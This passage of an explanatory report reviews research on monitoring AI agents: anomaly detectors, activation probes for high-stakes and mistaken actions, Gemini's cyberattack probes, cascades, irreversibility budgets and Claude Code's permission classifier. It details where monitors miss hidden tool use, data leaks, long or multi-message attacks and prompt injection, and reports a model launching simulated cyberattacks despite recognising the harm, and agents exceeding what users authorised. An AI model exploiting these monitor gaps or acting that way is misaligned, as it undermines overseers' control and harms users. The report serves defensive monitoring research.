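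If the measurements follow a multivariate normal distribution, the log of the probability density is a constant minus D²/2, where D is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean. The most distant cases are therefore also the least likely, and both measures rank cases in the same order. More flexible models estimate the density with a neural network. With any of these models, a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless cases keeps that rate only while new harmless cases resemble the ones the developers used to set it.

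### When foreign data looks more normal than the training data

A model can unexpectedly assign higher probability, and so lower surprisal, to unfamiliar data than to the kind of data it was trained on. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on new CIFAR-10 photographs and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The new CIFAR-10 photographs had an average surprisal of 3.464 bits per dimension, where a dimension is one colour value of one pixel, while the house numbers averaged only 2.389.

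Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that flagged improbable images would have scored the house numbers as more normal than the photographs it was supposed to accept. Two other kinds of image model had the same problem. The problem also appeared when the researchers trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, but not when they trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10.

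One explanation is that the most probable single outcome may be very different from a normal one. If a coin has a 60% chance of heads, the most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is 1,000 heads, with a surprisal of 737 bits. But nearly all the sequences that people would actually see have about 600 heads and a surprisal near 971 bits, the entropy of the 1,000 flips. Information theorists call these sequences the *typical set*.

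Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging data whose surprisal is too low as well as data whose surprisal is too high. For a batch of M inputs, their test flags the batch if

| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H | > ε

where H is the model's entropy, estimated from the average surprisal of its training data. They set ε by repeatedly drawing batches of normal data and seeing how much the average varied. The test caught several of the foreign datasets that had fooled the simpler method, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models. It can also miss foreign data that happens to have a normal level of surprisal.

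Flagging both unusually high and unusually low surprisal could help catch agents that get stuck repeating themselves. A monitor that flags only high surprisal would rate this repetition as safer than normal work.

Researchers still disagree about how much the typical set explains. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives the explanation some support. It shows that a more general version of the test worked well in earlier evaluations, so the failures don't prove that the models had learned the wrong densities. Zhang and others took the opposite view in 2021 and blamed errors in the models' estimates, according to *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026).

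Better estimates wouldn't remove every problem, because density depends on how one chooses to describe the data, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Suppose a measurement x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so no value is more normal than another. If an engineer records y = x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2√y), which is 5 when x is 0.1 but only 0.56 when x is 0.9. A rule that flags densities below 0.6 would now flag every x above about 0.83, although the events are the same. The problem is limited to continuous measurements, since relabelling a discrete outcome, such as a particular piece of text, doesn't change its probability.

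The complexity of the data also matters. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on an identity that compares the average log-likelihood of normal data P and foreign data Q under a model p:

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = D(Q‖p) − D(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H is entropy. For a detector to work, the left side must be positive. Suppose the model fits the normal data perfectly, so D(P‖p) is 0, while D(Q‖p) is 2. If the normal data has an entropy of 8 and the simpler foreign data has an entropy of 3, the difference is 2 − 0 + 3 − 8 = −3. The model then gives the foreign data a higher likelihood, despite fitting the normal data perfectly.

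Kim and Yoon tested this by adding random noise to the house numbers. Detection improved steadily as the noise increased, and AUROC soon approached 1. In their proposed fix, a separate image model measures how similar each input is to the normal data, and less similar inputs get more noise. The fix worked about as well when they threw away the original image and scored only the noise. This suggests that the similarity measure was responsible for the detection, because the noise contained no other information about the image.

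*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) also combines likelihood with a second measure, an estimate of how many independent directions the data can vary in around a given point. A region can have very high density but be so thin that it contains almost no probability, which would explain why image models never generate the foreign images to which they assign such high likelihood. By 2026 several fixes worked well on the standard image tests, but researchers hadn't agreed on one cause, and a plain likelihood threshold was still unreliable for images.

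The problem is much rarer in tables of measurements. Kim and colleagues tested a likelihood detector on 47 such datasets and got an average AUROC of 0.86, while the best of 13 other methods reached 0.84. Most of the datasets had fewer than 100 columns, and the columns were less strongly related than neighbouring pixels are. The researchers chose each method's settings to maximise its score on these same datasets, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high. They also don't count it as a failure when likelihood does worse than chance on a dataset if most other methods struggle there too.

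For agents, this suggests that counts of files, processes and connections are a safer basis for likelihood scores than thousands of raw activations. The counts may still lack the information a reviewer needs. When Kim and colleagues applied the likelihood detector to numerical summaries of text, its AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.76 on the four text datasets they report separately.

### An anomaly is not an attack

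Even if a detector identifies unusual events perfectly, most of those events may be harmless. Sommer and Paxson made this argument about computer networks in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They wanted to explain why few organisations used anomaly detectors to find intruders, despite many years of research and the success of machine learning in other fields.

One of their reasons is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding meaningful things unlike them. They also describe a *semantic gap*, in which a detector reports that some traffic differs from the reference set, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. That depends on what the organisation allows and what it is trying to protect. A large overnight transfer to a foreign server could be a theft at one company and a routine backup at another.

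Network traffic is more varied than people tend to expect, so harmless oddities are common and can far outnumber real attacks. Sommer and Paxson recommend aiming anomaly detection at a specific, well-understood threat and finding out what a detector is responding to before trusting its results.

Robotics has some of the conditions that they found missing in networks. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) detects when a robot is failing at its task by comparing the activations in its control model's last layer with those from normal operation. It recommends Mahalanobis distance as a good default because the method is simple and needs no extra training. The semantic gap is small here because developers have tuned the robot for particular tasks, so it probably doesn't know what to do in a situation unlike anything in its training data. The method also needs to detect only task failure, not successes that somebody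 would object to.

In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), Mahalanobis distance identified unfamiliar situations with 100% accuracy at every threshold tested. But it was prone to overfitting the calibration data, so its accuracy may drop if the inspection robot moves to a different site. General-purpose agents face this problem constantly because people keep giving them new tasks.

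### Anomaly detectors on agent runs

Harmful agent runs often look ordinary from the outside. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 sessions in which Claude Haiku 4.5 used tools inside an isolated environment. They logged every relevant system call, a program's request to the operating system to, for example, open a file or contact a server. In some sessions, a tool had been secretly altered or a document contained hidden instructions. An altered tool might copy the user's passwords to an attacker while still doing the requested job.

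The median malicious session matched the median harmless one on each of the system-call measurements most useful for detection. Harmless work also starts programs, searches folders and contacts servers. The two groups differed mainly in the top tenth of each measurement, so a detector that flags extreme values would miss a typical attack unless the attack combined ordinary values in an unusual way. King and colleagues did usefully detect attacks from these logs, but mostly with detectors trained on labelled attacks. Those detectors can learn which extremes matter, whereas a detector trained only on normal sessions must treat all extremes alike.

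Several detectors examine the agent's plan or steps instead of its system calls. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports that standard methods that use no labelled examples had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of at most 0.69. A detector that flags every run scores 0.67 when half the runs are anomalous, so if the test had that balance, these methods were hardly better than flagging everything.

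Advani's own detector learns whether a plan fits its task and whether its steps follow a sensible order. It scored between 0.88 and 0.94 on balanced sets and takes 32 milliseconds per plan, which is fast enough to check plans before the agent acts. Precision would be far lower in ordinary use, where anomalies are much rarer, because a detector with 90% precision and 90% recall on a balanced set still flags 10% of normal plans.

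Most anomalies in these tests are mistakes rather than serious harm. *TrajAD* (2026) creates its anomalous examples by altering a step in a good run and letting the agent continue. General-purpose models struggled to spot the altered runs, and a specially trained detector did better. In *MAADBench* (2026), which tests groups of agents working on puzzles, the most common failures were poor reasoning and errors passed on from earlier steps.

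Detectors trained on harmful examples can also raise false alarms when they meet material from new sources. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested detectors on *skills*, which are packages of instructions and code that add to what an agent can do. The skills came from sources absent from the detectors' training data. The learned detectors caught 94% to 96% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62% to 64% of the harmless ones. Two existing security scanners flagged at most about 1% of the harmless skills, but one caught only 2.5% of the malicious skills and the other caught none. The sources differed in how their skills were written and labelled, so unfamiliarity may not be the only reason for the false alarms.

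### Anomaly detectors on internal activations

An agent whose actions look normal may still be processing information in an unusual way. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested whether a model's activations reveal this. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob.

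The detectors' reference set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The researchers then tested the detectors on hard questions with new names of both kinds. This is a fairly demanding test because the harmless cases were also unlike the reference set, so a detector couldn't succeed just by flagging new questions.

Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. Results varied greatly between tasks. On questions about city populations, the average over all detectors was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, even though Llama had learned the faulty behaviour. On arithmetic tasks, Llama's averages were between 0.89 and 0.97. Most detectors based on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks, so running several of them would add little protection.

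The shortcut sometimes gives the right answer, so unusual processing can be separated from a bad result. For Mistral, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 0.83 on questions where the shortcut and the correct method agreed, and 0.79 where they disagreed. The detector was responding to how the model reached its answer and did no better when the answer was wrong. That could help someone investigating a model, but a reviewer would receive many cases in which nothing had gone wrong.

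Other detectors measure how activations change from one layer to the next. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) divides each change by its usual variation, so a small shift in a normally steady dimension counts heavily. The method then combines the layers' scores and stops the model from answering if the total exceeds a threshold. This approach makes the detector more sensitive, but the reference set still determines which shifts count as unusual.

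Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured both missed harm and false alarms in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a classifier to detect unsafe conversations, then tested it on seven kinds of misconduct held out of its training data. They also combined it with two anomaly scores, the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's activations and *perplexity*, which rises with the average surprisal of the conversation's tokens. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

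Safe conversations were translated into Swahili to test how monitors respond to harmless but unfamiliar material. The results below are for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a model from 2024.

| Monitor | New misconduct caught, average | Hidden tool use caught | Insecure code caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 38.8% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.9% |
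| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 8.5% | 1.8% | 98.4% |

Adding Mahalanobis distance raised the detection rate for the new misconduct by six percentage points, but it also flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili, a new kind of material. The false-positive rate on familiar material was 1%.

The best monitor in the table missed more than 90% of the hidden tool use conversations, in which the assistant secretly did things like send private data to outsiders or change permissions. It also missed 98% of the insecure code. Feng and colleagues found that perplexity works well when many words are unusual, as in extreme flattery, but that averaging hides unusual tokens when there are only a few, as it does with step entropy.

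The false alarms were easy to reduce once somebody knew about them. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set cut the rate from 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering the average share of misconduct caught. This is a good reason to keep updating a detector. However, somebody has to review the first examples of each new kind of work, and mistakenly approving a harmful one could make similar cases look normal.

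### Novelty and harm in one example

Suppose an agent that helps run an online shop takes 10,000 actions in a month, ten of them harmful. The table gives an example and the number of actions for each combination of novelty and harm.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Checks stock levels, as it does every hour (9,690) | Sends the weekly customer list to a supplier whose email account an attacker now controls (6) |
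| **New** | Converts product photos to a format it has never used (300) | Uploads the customer list to an unknown server (4) |

A detector that flags 90% of new actions and 1% of familiar ones would raise about 371 flags. On average, fewer than four of the flagged actions would be harmful, a precision of about 1%. A reviewer would almost certainly see the photo conversion but not the email to the supplier.

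Improving the detector would barely help, because detecting novelty can catch only the harmful actions that are new. A detector that flagged every new action and no familiar ones would raise 304 flags, catch four harmful actions and miss six. Its AUROC would be 1 for novelty but only about 0.68 for harm.

The same detector would work very well on a production line where all ten faults looked new and only three harmless events in 10,000 did, because ten of its 13 flags would be real faults. At the shop, adding the photo conversion to the reference set would remove some false alarms, but it wouldn't help catch the email to the supplier. That email has the same recipient and the same kind of attachment as last week's, so a monitor could catch it only if it had information that the account is no longer safe or that a customer list is too sensitive to send without a check.

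## Probes trained to recognise high stakes

Probes, like some of the anomaly detectors in the previous section, use a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Those detectors measure only how unusual the activations are, but developers train a probe on labelled examples, so they can choose what it detects. For the online shop, they could train a probe to recognise sensitive data, and it might flag the customer list even though the agent emails that list every week.

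### From activations to a score

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. To build a probe, developers pick one layer, often near the middle, and record its activations for many labelled texts. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If aᵢ is the list of activations for token i and θ is the list of weights, the token's score is θ · aᵢ.

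Most texts have many tokens, so the probe has to *pool* them into one score. Mean pooling averages the scores of all the tokens, while max pooling keeps only the highest. An *attention probe* learns how much each token should count. It has two lists of weights, q and v, and calculates

f = Σ wᵢ (v · aᵢ), where wᵢ = exp(q · aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · aⱼ)

Here v · aᵢ is the evidence from token i, and wᵢ is that token's share of the total weight. The probe then converts f into a number between 0 and 1:

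p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

Training adjusts q and v so that p moves towards 1 for high-stakes texts and towards 0 for low-stakes ones. The language model doesn't change.

Suppose a request contains the words "jammer" and "research", with evidence of 4 and −2. Mean pooling gives f = 1 and a score of 0.73. If q · a is 0 for "jammer" and 2 for "research", an attention probe gives "research" 88% of the weight, so f falls to −1.3 and the score to 0.22. These numbers are invented, but *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar real case, in which "jammer" provided strong evidence of high stakes but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the request as low-stakes.

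### A probe for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues call an interaction high-stakes if its context indicates that a model's outputs or actions could have substantial real-world consequences. They built their probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers. They used layer 31, which they chose by training preliminary probes on part of their data and testing them on the rest.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training data, about 8,000 short texts. It first invented pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same subject area and the same kind of people. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is illegally dumping waste into the sea, while another teacher's students lose interest in a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message that somebody in each situation might send. The messages varied in length, tone and style, and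 were in English, French, German or Hindi.

The researchers tested the probes on six very different datasets: harmful requests to a chatbot, doctors' reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, prompts written to provoke harmful answers, and simulated conversations in which a model uses tools. The best probes had an average AUROC of about 0.92 on these datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on new texts from GPT-4o. Attention probes and mean pooling did well, while probes that used only the last token or the highest score usually did worse. This may be because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

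Language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters performed about as well as the probes but needed about a million times as much computation. An attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion. This comparison leaves out the computation that produces the activations, because Llama is already running to answer the user. The probe's advantage would disappear if a team had to run a second large model just to get activations, for example because its agent uses a commercial model that doesn't provide them.

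At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor, Llama-3.3-70B instructed to classify the conversation, caught 55%. If 10 in 10,000 actions were high-stakes, the probe would catch about four of them and raise about 100 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using probes as a first filter with a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%. That would raise thousands of false alarms per 10,000 actions, too many for a person to check, though a second model could.

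A few labelled examples from the setting where a probe will run can improve it a lot. McKenzie and colleagues report that the average AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.94 with 32 such examples, and to more than 0.97 with 256. The last figure is higher than that of any language-model monitor they tested. But they didn't train those monitors on the extra examples, so the comparison doesn't show that probes learn better from the same data.

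### When the probe is unsure

McKenzie and colleagues also combined the two kinds of monitor in a *cascade*, in which a classifier that uses little compute handles most cases and sends the rest to one that uses more. The probe scores every conversation, and those closest to its median score go to a language model. The final score for these conversations is the average of the two monitors' scores. With one version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for this task, sending 40% of conversations worked as well as sending them all. Adding a much smaller language model improved the results even though it performed worse than the probe, so the two monitors probably make different mistakes.

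The probe's uncertainty about whether a conversation is high-stakes is different from the agent's uncertainty about what to do next. An agent that can't decide between two names for a scratch file has high action entropy, but a good probe would give the choice a score near zero. If an agent is certain that it should delete a folder called `archive_final`, its entropy is close to zero, but the probe's score may be near the middle because the text doesn't show whether anyone needs the folder. Only the second case would go to the larger model, so a cascade can catch a confident mistake that action entropy misses.

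Using the median works in this experiment because half the test cases are high-stakes, so the hardest cases are likely to score near the middle. With real agents, nearly all actions near the median would be harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are high-stakes and the probe ranks them all in its top 2,000. If the larger model checked the 1,000 actions nearest the median, ranked from about 4,500 to 5,500, it would check none of the high-stakes ones. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend this rule for real deployments, where they expect a high-stakes score to prompt a closer look.

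A cascade also can't correct a probe that gives a dangerous action a very low score, because the larger model never receives that action.

### What the labels measure

Both the training and test labels came from GPT-4o, so the probes may have learned to recognise what GPT-4o rates as high-stakes. It rated each text from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded texts with ratings from 4 to 7 or with low confidence. They then balanced the test sets so that half the cases were high-stakes. Real conversations include the ambiguous cases, which are presumably the hardest to classify, and high-stakes cases are probably much rarer in them. The probes would therefore make more mistakes and have much lower precision in ordinary use.

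To check the labels, the researchers themselves rated 20 texts from each test set, with two people rating each text.

| Test set | Test cases | Two people agreed | A person and GPT-4o agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 2,984 | 80% | 89% |
| Simulated tool use | 734 | 79% | 87% |
| Doctors' reports | 604 | 85% | 93% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 86 | 78% | 84% |
| Mental health posts | 540 | 85% | 92% |
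| Provocative prompts | 1,513 | 58% | 75% |
| Average | | 78% | 87% |

People agreed with GPT-4o more often than with each other. One would expect this if GPT-4o gave the consensus answer and each person independently disagreed with it 13% of the time. Two people would then agree in 0.87² + 0.13², or about 77%, of cases. With so few texts, the margins of error for the two averages overlap, but GPT-4o's labels seem a reasonable substitute for these people's judgement.

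However, the raters were the researchers who had designed the project, and they rated texts from sets from which the ambiguous cases had been removed. They also read the same text as GPT-4o and didn't know what happened afterwards. Their agreement shows that people and GPT-4o tend to rate the same conversations as high-stakes, not that either can predict which actions cause harm.

The scores also don't measure how much is at stake. The researchers reduced the ratings to two classes, so a score of 0.99 rather than 0.8 means the probe is more confident that the stakes are high, not that the possible harm is greater. A conversation about a broken leg and one about a failing nuclear reactor could have the same score.

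### Words, topics and actions

Probes sometimes respond to individual words. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a message about carrying a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but changed its answer when they removed the word "emergency". Humour could lower the score of a serious message, and calling money laundering "responsible" could also lower the score. A request for instructions on harassing people could score lower if it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

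The researchers had tried to keep the probe from relying on revealing words by removing the texts that contained the most revealing ones. A simple classifier based only on which words appeared still reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data. But a word-based classifier did much worse than the attention probe on the six test sets, so the probe must have learned more than a list of alarming words.

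A probe trained to recognise high stakes may instead have learned to recognise serious topics. The paired training messages come from the same subject area, but illegal chemical dumping is a more alarming topic than compost, so a probe could often tell the pairs apart without using any information about what anyone might do. An agent that works with hospital records deals with a serious topic at every step, so the probe might give a high score to every action in the run, from listing the files to deleting them.

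Pooling can make this worse. If an agent's run contains 10,000 tokens and its next command adds 20, mean pooling gives the command only 0.2% of the weight. The probe's score would barely depend on whether the command displays a patient's records or deletes them. Developers could pool only the command's tokens, whose activations can still contain information from earlier in the run. But this probe's training data contained no tool use, and only about 11% of the test cases did.

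The probe also missed many high-stakes cases in the tool-use set. McKenzie and colleagues explain that the stakes sometimes depend on how a company uses the model. Looking up a stock price seems routine, for example, but it is high-stakes if a financial company's customers trade on the answer. The words and topic are ordinary, so to recognise the stakes the monitor would need to know who relies on the result.

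Even a perfect high-stakes probe wouldn't show whether the agent is about to do something wrong. High stakes are defined by what could happen, so the probe's score, like the range of action values, should be high for all three deletions in the earlier four-case example. High stakes aren't a reliable sign of misconduct either. As the stakes rose, Llama-3.3-70B deceived people more often in some tests designed to elicit deception and less often in another.

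### Probes for mistakes

A *correctness probe* estimates whether a model's answer or action is wrong. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) applies this idea to agents' tool calls. Probes that used activations from the middle layers could detect kinds of errors that weren't in their training data, which suggests that those layers contain fairly general information about whether a call is correct. Performance also varied with the model's size and post-training, the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

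Unlike entropy, a correctness probe might detect a mistake even when the model assigns a high probability to the wrong output, because the model's activations might still contain information about the mistake. But a correctness probe doesn't measure how much a mistake matters, which is the opposite of a stakes probe's weakness. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of misspelling a search query, which would waste $1 of computing time, and a 2% chance of sending a $5,000 refund to the wrong person. The expected losses are $0.30 and $100, but the correctness probe would rank the search query first.

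A stakes probe would rank the refund first, but it would give the same score to a correct refund. Multiplying the two scores could help, but the stakes probe's score isn't an amount, so the product wouldn't be an expected loss in dollars. Lin and colleagues argue that a wrong action now matters only if it would change the outcome. Neither probe measures this by itself, since an agent might make a serious mistake and still have many chances to correct it.

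### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind uses probes to monitor what people ask its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind this system, which detects requests for help with cyberattacks. Many legitimate requests look similar, such as asking how a past break-in worked or for a security review of code. The researchers included these as harmless examples in both training and testing, so the probe couldn't do well just by recognising the topic of hacking.

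Long prompts were the main difficulty. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts with harmful requests hidden in up to about a million tokens of code. An attention probe missed 88% of these prompts, and a mean-pooling probe missed 99%.

Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request has q · a = 8 and every other token has 0. Each harmful token then gets about 3,000 times as much weight as any other token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the request gets 99% of the total weight, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens it gets only 14%. The rest goes to harmless code, so the request may no longer determine the score.

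The researchers solved this by calculating an attention-weighted average for every window of 10 tokens and using the highest average. A harmful request then counts as much in a long prompt as in a short one. Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute. Using the highest single-token score was riskier, because any token in a long harmless prompt could score high. One such probe flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

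| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several messages missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with mean pooling | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe with windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The last row shows how well Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, classified the prompts. The windowed probe did better than Gemini on long attacks and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, but it missed about twice as many attacks that built up over several messages. This is worrying for agents, because harm in a long run can also build up over many steps, and a window of 10 tokens covers only a small part of one step.

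Kramár and colleagues' cascade uses two thresholds. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model for a decision. Unlike a fixed band around the median, these thresholds can be anywhere in the range of scores, so developers can place them where consulting the language model helps most. One cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The best results came from sending about 8% of prompts to Flash, though the margins of error were wide.

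"Errors" here means a weighted average in which Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times the weight of a missed attack. They chose this weighting because attacks are very rare and they wanted to avoid blocking legitimate users. The windowed probe's weighted error was 2.6%, even though it missed 42% of the disguised attacks. A team guarding a customer database might want to give missed attacks far more weight and accept more false alarms.

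This system checks what users ask for before Gemini does anything. Kramár and colleagues didn't test whether probes could flag a model's output partway through, and they leave training probes on outputs to future work. OpenAI uses probes as the first stage in monitoring its internal agents, but the error rates Kramár and colleagues found may not apply there.

### Probes on agents' actions

Research on agents suggests that harmful text and harmful behaviour may need separate probes. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) examined runs that were unsafe even though no single message was harmful. The outputs of guard models, which are trained to classify unsafe text, didn't reliably reveal this risk, but probes could detect it from internal activations. The activation direction for unsafe runs was nearly at right angles to the one for harmful text.

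The angle matters because a linear probe's score is a dot product. If its weights are w and the risk of an unsafe run shifts the activations by r, the score changes by

w · r = |w| |r| cos φ

where φ is the angle between w and r. At 90 degrees the change is zero, and at 85 degrees it is only 9% of what it would be if the directions matched. A probe trained on harmful text could therefore work perfectly on conversations and still barely respond when an agent combines harmless-looking steps into an unsafe run. McKenzie and colleagues' probe might have the same problem, since it learned from single messages, but nobody has shown that it does.

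Other probes detect the situation an agent is in. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses a probe to detect when an agent has read hidden instructions from an attacker, for example on a web page. When the probe detects them, software adds text to the start of the agent's reasoning to help it deal with the risk. A false alarm does little harm, because the agent can carry on with its task.

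Sending every alarm to a person would cost more. The probe may flag an agent that ignores the attacker's instructions as well as one that obeys them, because both were exposed to the same text. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) makes this distinction in its title and cites another paper, "Internal-state probes read the situation, not the action", which reports three negative results for detecting misaligned actions in advance.

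Agents can also recognise a risk and go ahead anyway. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 frequently launched cyberattacks in simulations even where it answered, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. A probe for recognised harm might flag such an attack, but it might also flag an agent that recognises the harm and stops.

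### Separating novelty from stakes

None of these studies varied novelty and stakes independently, so it remains unclear how much a high-stakes probe responds to unfamiliar material. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on texts with one language, length, tone or style, tested them on others, and found no significant effect on accuracy. This is good evidence that an unfamiliar way of writing doesn't make the probe much less accurate, but they didn't test unfamiliar tasks or actions.

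Their six test sets are weaker evidence. The harmful requests were more predictable to Llama than the training texts, and the provocative prompts were less predictable. The probe did well on both, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.90. But the predictability figures are averages for whole datasets, so the high-stakes texts within each one could still have been more unusual than the rest.

Feng and colleagues' experiment, described in the previous section, comes closer. Their classifier caught some new kinds of misconduct without flagging harmless conversations in Swahili, so it wasn't flagging everything unfamiliar. However, the Swahili conversations were unfamiliar because of their language, while the misconduct was unfamiliar because of its content. The classifier was also meant to detect unsafe behaviour, not high stakes.

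A direct test could have an agent run the same delete command in four situations. The folder would be either one the agent uses every day or one it has never opened, and would contain either spare copies or the only copy of a company's accounts. A good stakes probe should score the deletion higher when the folder holds the only copy, and its scores shouldn't depend on which folder the agent uses. The agent would need to have read something that shows whether other copies exist, because otherwise its activations would be the same in both cases and no probe could tell them apart.

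## Classifiers and rules that judge an action by its effects

A probe can use only what the agent has read, but a separate program can check the system directly. It can estimate the effects of a proposed command from the command itself, the files it would change and the user's instructions, without measuring the agent's uncertainty. The simplest of these programs use a fixed list of risky tools, while the most thorough first run the command on a copy of the system.

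### Fixed rules and irreversibility scores

One fixed rule is to review only actions that change something. *SABER* (2025), a method for making agents safer, separates *mutating* actions, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund, from those that only gather information. This rule is very easy to apply, but it doesn't distinguish between correcting a typo and deleting a database.

A score for each tool call allows finer distinctions. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes this for military agents. Each call a gets an irreversibility score ι(a) between 0 and 1, and the software keeps a running total:

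I(t) = Σ ι(aⱼ)

When the total reaches a budget set by the commander, the agent pauses until a person authorises it to continue.

The budget can catch gradual harm, but only if the scores suit the task. In the earlier example, an agent leaked a customer database in 100 parts, any 60 of which were enough to reconstruct it. With a budget of 5 and a score of 0.1 per part, the agent would pause after sending 50 parts, too few to reconstruct the database. With a score of 0.05, it would pause only after sending all 100. A single completely irreversible action would use only a fifth of this budget, so a team would also need a limit for individual actions. Because the total never falls, 500 harmless calls with a score of 0.01 would also pause the agent. Sahoo illustrates the idea with an invented drone mission and doesn't test it on real agents.

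### Why the name of the tool isn't enough

Using `git push` to send a company's code to its own private repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public one could leak it. Any fixed risk score for `git push` will be too high for the first case or too low for the second. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a click, though one of the simplest actions an agent can take on a screen, is high-risk if it confirms a deletion.

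Rules that match words can also flag harmless actions. In *SafeClaw-R* (2026), a safety system for personal assistants blocked or held up 7 of 205 harmless operations in Google Workspace. One rule treated "discard drafts" as risky because it matched the word "drafts", although discarding a draft makes it less likely that anyone will see it.

Even the full command may not show what running it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what `clean` deletes. In one of the paper's two example projects, `clean` removes only the build folder, while in the other it removes the source code and its history.

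Permission matters as well as effects. A user may want an old database deleted, but the same deletion would be a disaster if nobody had asked for it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests safety systems on each operation in four authorisation contexts, which penalises systems that judge only the operation.

### Anthropic's permission check

Claude Code's automatic check is meant to judge both an action's effects and whether it is permitted. *Permission modes*, in Anthropic's product documentation, describes a fixed order of steps. The user's own rules apply first and can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. While the check is on, Claude Code ignores very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python command. It then approves most read-only actions, as well as edits to files in the project folder that are outside certain protected locations. Nearly everything else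 goes to a classifier, a language model separate from the agent. Anthropic lets project edits skip the classifier because people can review them later through version control.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tools' outputs, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier became worse at catching *overeager* actions, in which an agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

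The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no in a single token and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the same material before making the final decision.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
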